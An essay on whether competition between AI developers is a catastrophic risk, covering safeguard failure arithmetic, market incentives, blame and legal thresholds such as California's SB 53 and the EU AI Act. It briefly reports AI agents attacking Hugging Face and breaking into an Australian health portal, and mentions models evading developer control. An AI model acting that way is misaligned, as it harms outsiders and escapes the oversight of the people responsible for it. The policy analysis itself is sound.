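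The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk tend to worry about it, and specialists usually give extreme outcomes higher odds than successful forecasters do. The threshold is also low in places. One expert noted that it would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

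### Putting a number on a cause

A sceptic can object that the 16.6% has no clear meaning, because a catastrophe is an event and competition isn't something that happens on a particular day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) partly agree. In their October analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they include competitive deployment among the possible paths to extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but they add that competition "often operates through other mechanisms rather than as a separate initiating event".

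This objection counts against calling competition a risk in its own right, but a risk factor can still be measured. Doctors can estimate how many deaths smoking causes even though each smoker dies of a particular disease. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a similar measure for existential risk factors, such as war between great powers. He compares the current chance of catastrophe with the chance if the factor were reduced as far as possible.

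Suppose an AI company has five safeguards: testing before release, limits on what a model can access, monitoring, emergency shutdown and outside inspection. A catastrophe happens only if all five fail. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five fail in 0.1^5 of cases, or one in 100,000. Then rivals speed up, and the company shortens its tests, loosens its limits and gives its inspectors less time.

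| Failure rate of each safeguard | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 30% | about 1 in 412 |
| 40% | about 1 in 98 |

If competition raises the failure rate of each of five independent safeguards from 10% to 40%, all five fail together 1,024 times as often. By Ord's measure, competition then accounts for almost the entire risk. Investigators would still trace every disaster to the five failed safeguards, and each decision to weaken one might have looked minor.

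The example optimistically assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss common-mode failure, in which one shared weakness makes several systems fail together. Suppose a rush to match a rival disables all five safeguards at once in 1% of cases, while each still fails 10% of the time overall. All five then fail together in about 1 in 100 cases, as often as when each failed independently 40% of the time. The average number of failed safeguards stays at 0.5 per case, so a manager who checked each safeguard separately would notice no change.

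Nobody knows the real failure rates, but people can observe some of the ways competition might affect them. Sienicki and Sienicki list possible effects on evaluation, access, safety margins, deployment timing and willingness to coordinate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But if other companies adopted the same rule, one such release could lead several of them to relax their requirements at once.

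Competition may still be too general to count as a catastrophic risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that "structural" describes a perspective on risk and not a category of it. Incentives play some part in almost every accident and misuse, so it makes sense to ask how much they matter for a particular danger, or how much changing them would help, but not what share of AI risk is "structural". This is a fair criticism of the Delphi list, which put competition in its own row beside the dangers it contributes to. But unlike gravity, competition is stronger in some industries and years than in others, and governments can weaken it.

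Ord's measure also needs a sensible comparison. Without any competition in AI, a single company or state might control the technology, and the experts in the Delphi study gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe. Merging all the frontier developers would end their race but could make things worse. Comparing today's competition with competition under common safety rules is more informative.

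### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also put careless companies at a disadvantage. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In 2023 California suspended the permits of General Motors' Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the benefits of reliable systems can outweigh the pressure to hurry.

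In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes misuse, misalignment and damage to society more likely. They also explain that drug companies compete fiercely without racing to the bottom on safety because regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, injured patients can sue, and doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a proven record.

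Competition didn't create most of these arrangements. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Grey and Segerie describe a similar delay in finance, where firms adopted high-speed trading programs before exchanges had adequate automatic trading pauses. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by as much as 9% and mostly recovered within an hour. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares.

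Customers reward safety that they can see and that protects them. A business will probably drop a coding agent that keeps deleting its files. But Hugging Face wasn't an OpenAI customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and neither were the Australians whose health portal an agent broke into, so they couldn't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Markets also reward safety after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is permanent. The argument that markets reward reliable products is therefore reassuring about everyday failures but much weaker for rare, severe ones that harm outsiders.

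### Who answers for a race

Calling a danger structural can sound like an excuse. In a comment on a 2023 forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests there was "no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". "Accident" doesn't have that effect when a company is selling a product; people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Saeri and colleagues describe a related problem, the "accountability sink", in which many people share responsibility for something and nobody is held accountable.

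The Uber case suggests that ignoring structural causes doesn't make blame fairer. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car failed, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was probably at fault, but she wasn't the one who had switched off the brake. Looking only at the last step put the blame on the person with the least power over how the company tested its cars.

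Explaining why people did something doesn't excuse them. A commenter on Whittlestone's post pointed out that the law has degrees of blame between malice and bad luck. A person can intend a harm, foresee it as a side effect, knowingly risk it, or fail to notice a risk that they should have noticed. A developer that believes a model is dangerous and releases it to keep up with rivals is knowingly running a risk. Competition may reduce how much people blame the developer, but the developer still chose to release the model.

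The experts in the Delphi study combined the two ideas. They gave developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments and regulators overseeing them, a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Users and the general public, whom they thought most exposed to harm, mostly got 2 or 3. Some went further, and one wrote that companies that lobby against regulation should bear far more responsibility than they otherwise would.

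### Whether there is time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and industries where errors can kill people have strict rules. They accept that competing companies may cut corners, but regard this as a familiar problem that regulators can deal with one industry at a time.

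So far, productivity and job figures mostly fit their forecast. If hospitals and power companies adopt AI over twenty years, their regulators will see many small failures before a large one.

But some dangers arise before a technology spreads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's own tests and had no customers. Races between developers also shorten the time that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Much of their work is finding out when a model is too dangerous to develop further, which helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also encourages secrecy, while legislation and public debate need openness as well as time.

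Competition can therefore be dangerous even if AI diffuses slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case when AI enters an industry that regulators already watch closely, but their case is weakest for what happens inside frontier developers, which few outsiders can inspect.

### What the law counts

Writers who agree that a danger is real may still disagree about whether it is catastrophic, because their thresholds are very different:

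| Source | Smallest harm that counts | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | No number: a significant impact on the European market | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | No |
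| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad | No: "a set of related events" counts |
| Grey and Segerie | About a tenth of humanity affected | No |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk qualifies only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come "from a single incident" to which the model materially contributes. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

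This threshold is by far the lowest in the table for a sudden disaster, but gradual harm can't meet it. A thousand unrelated frauds costing $2 million each wouldn't count, although they would do $2 billion of damage. A slow transfer of decisions from people to machines wouldn't count either, even if it were complete. Competition matters under SB 53 only if it makes a qualifying incident more likely. A developer can also describe its own safeguards without saying how its rivals affect them.

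The European definition does not require a single event. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must come from the special capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its effects must be able to spread widely. Those effects can include harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, and the Code's list of signs that a risk is systemic includes harms that build on one another and harms that are hard to reverse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse could fit that description.

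Competition itself doesn't qualify as a catastrophic risk even in Europe, because it isn't a capability of any model. Both laws place duties on each developer individually, whereas competitive pressure arises between developers. The laws may still ease that pressure, because they apply to rivals too.

Under a single-incident rule, a company can tell what it has to plan for, and a court can tell whether it happened. If the rule covered any set of related events, someone would have to decide which events were related, and companies would argue about it for years. Legislators could keep the narrow definition for companies' duties and monitor competition separately, for instance by requiring developers to report when they shorten a test or relax a safeguard because of a rival's release. The reports would help show whether safeguards weaken at several companies at the same time.

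The classification matters for competition law too. If officials see competition between AI developers only as a benefit, an agreement among them to test models for longer looks like a cartel. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge such an agreement, and the department's answer may depend on whether its lawyers accept that competition can also raise the risk of a disaster.
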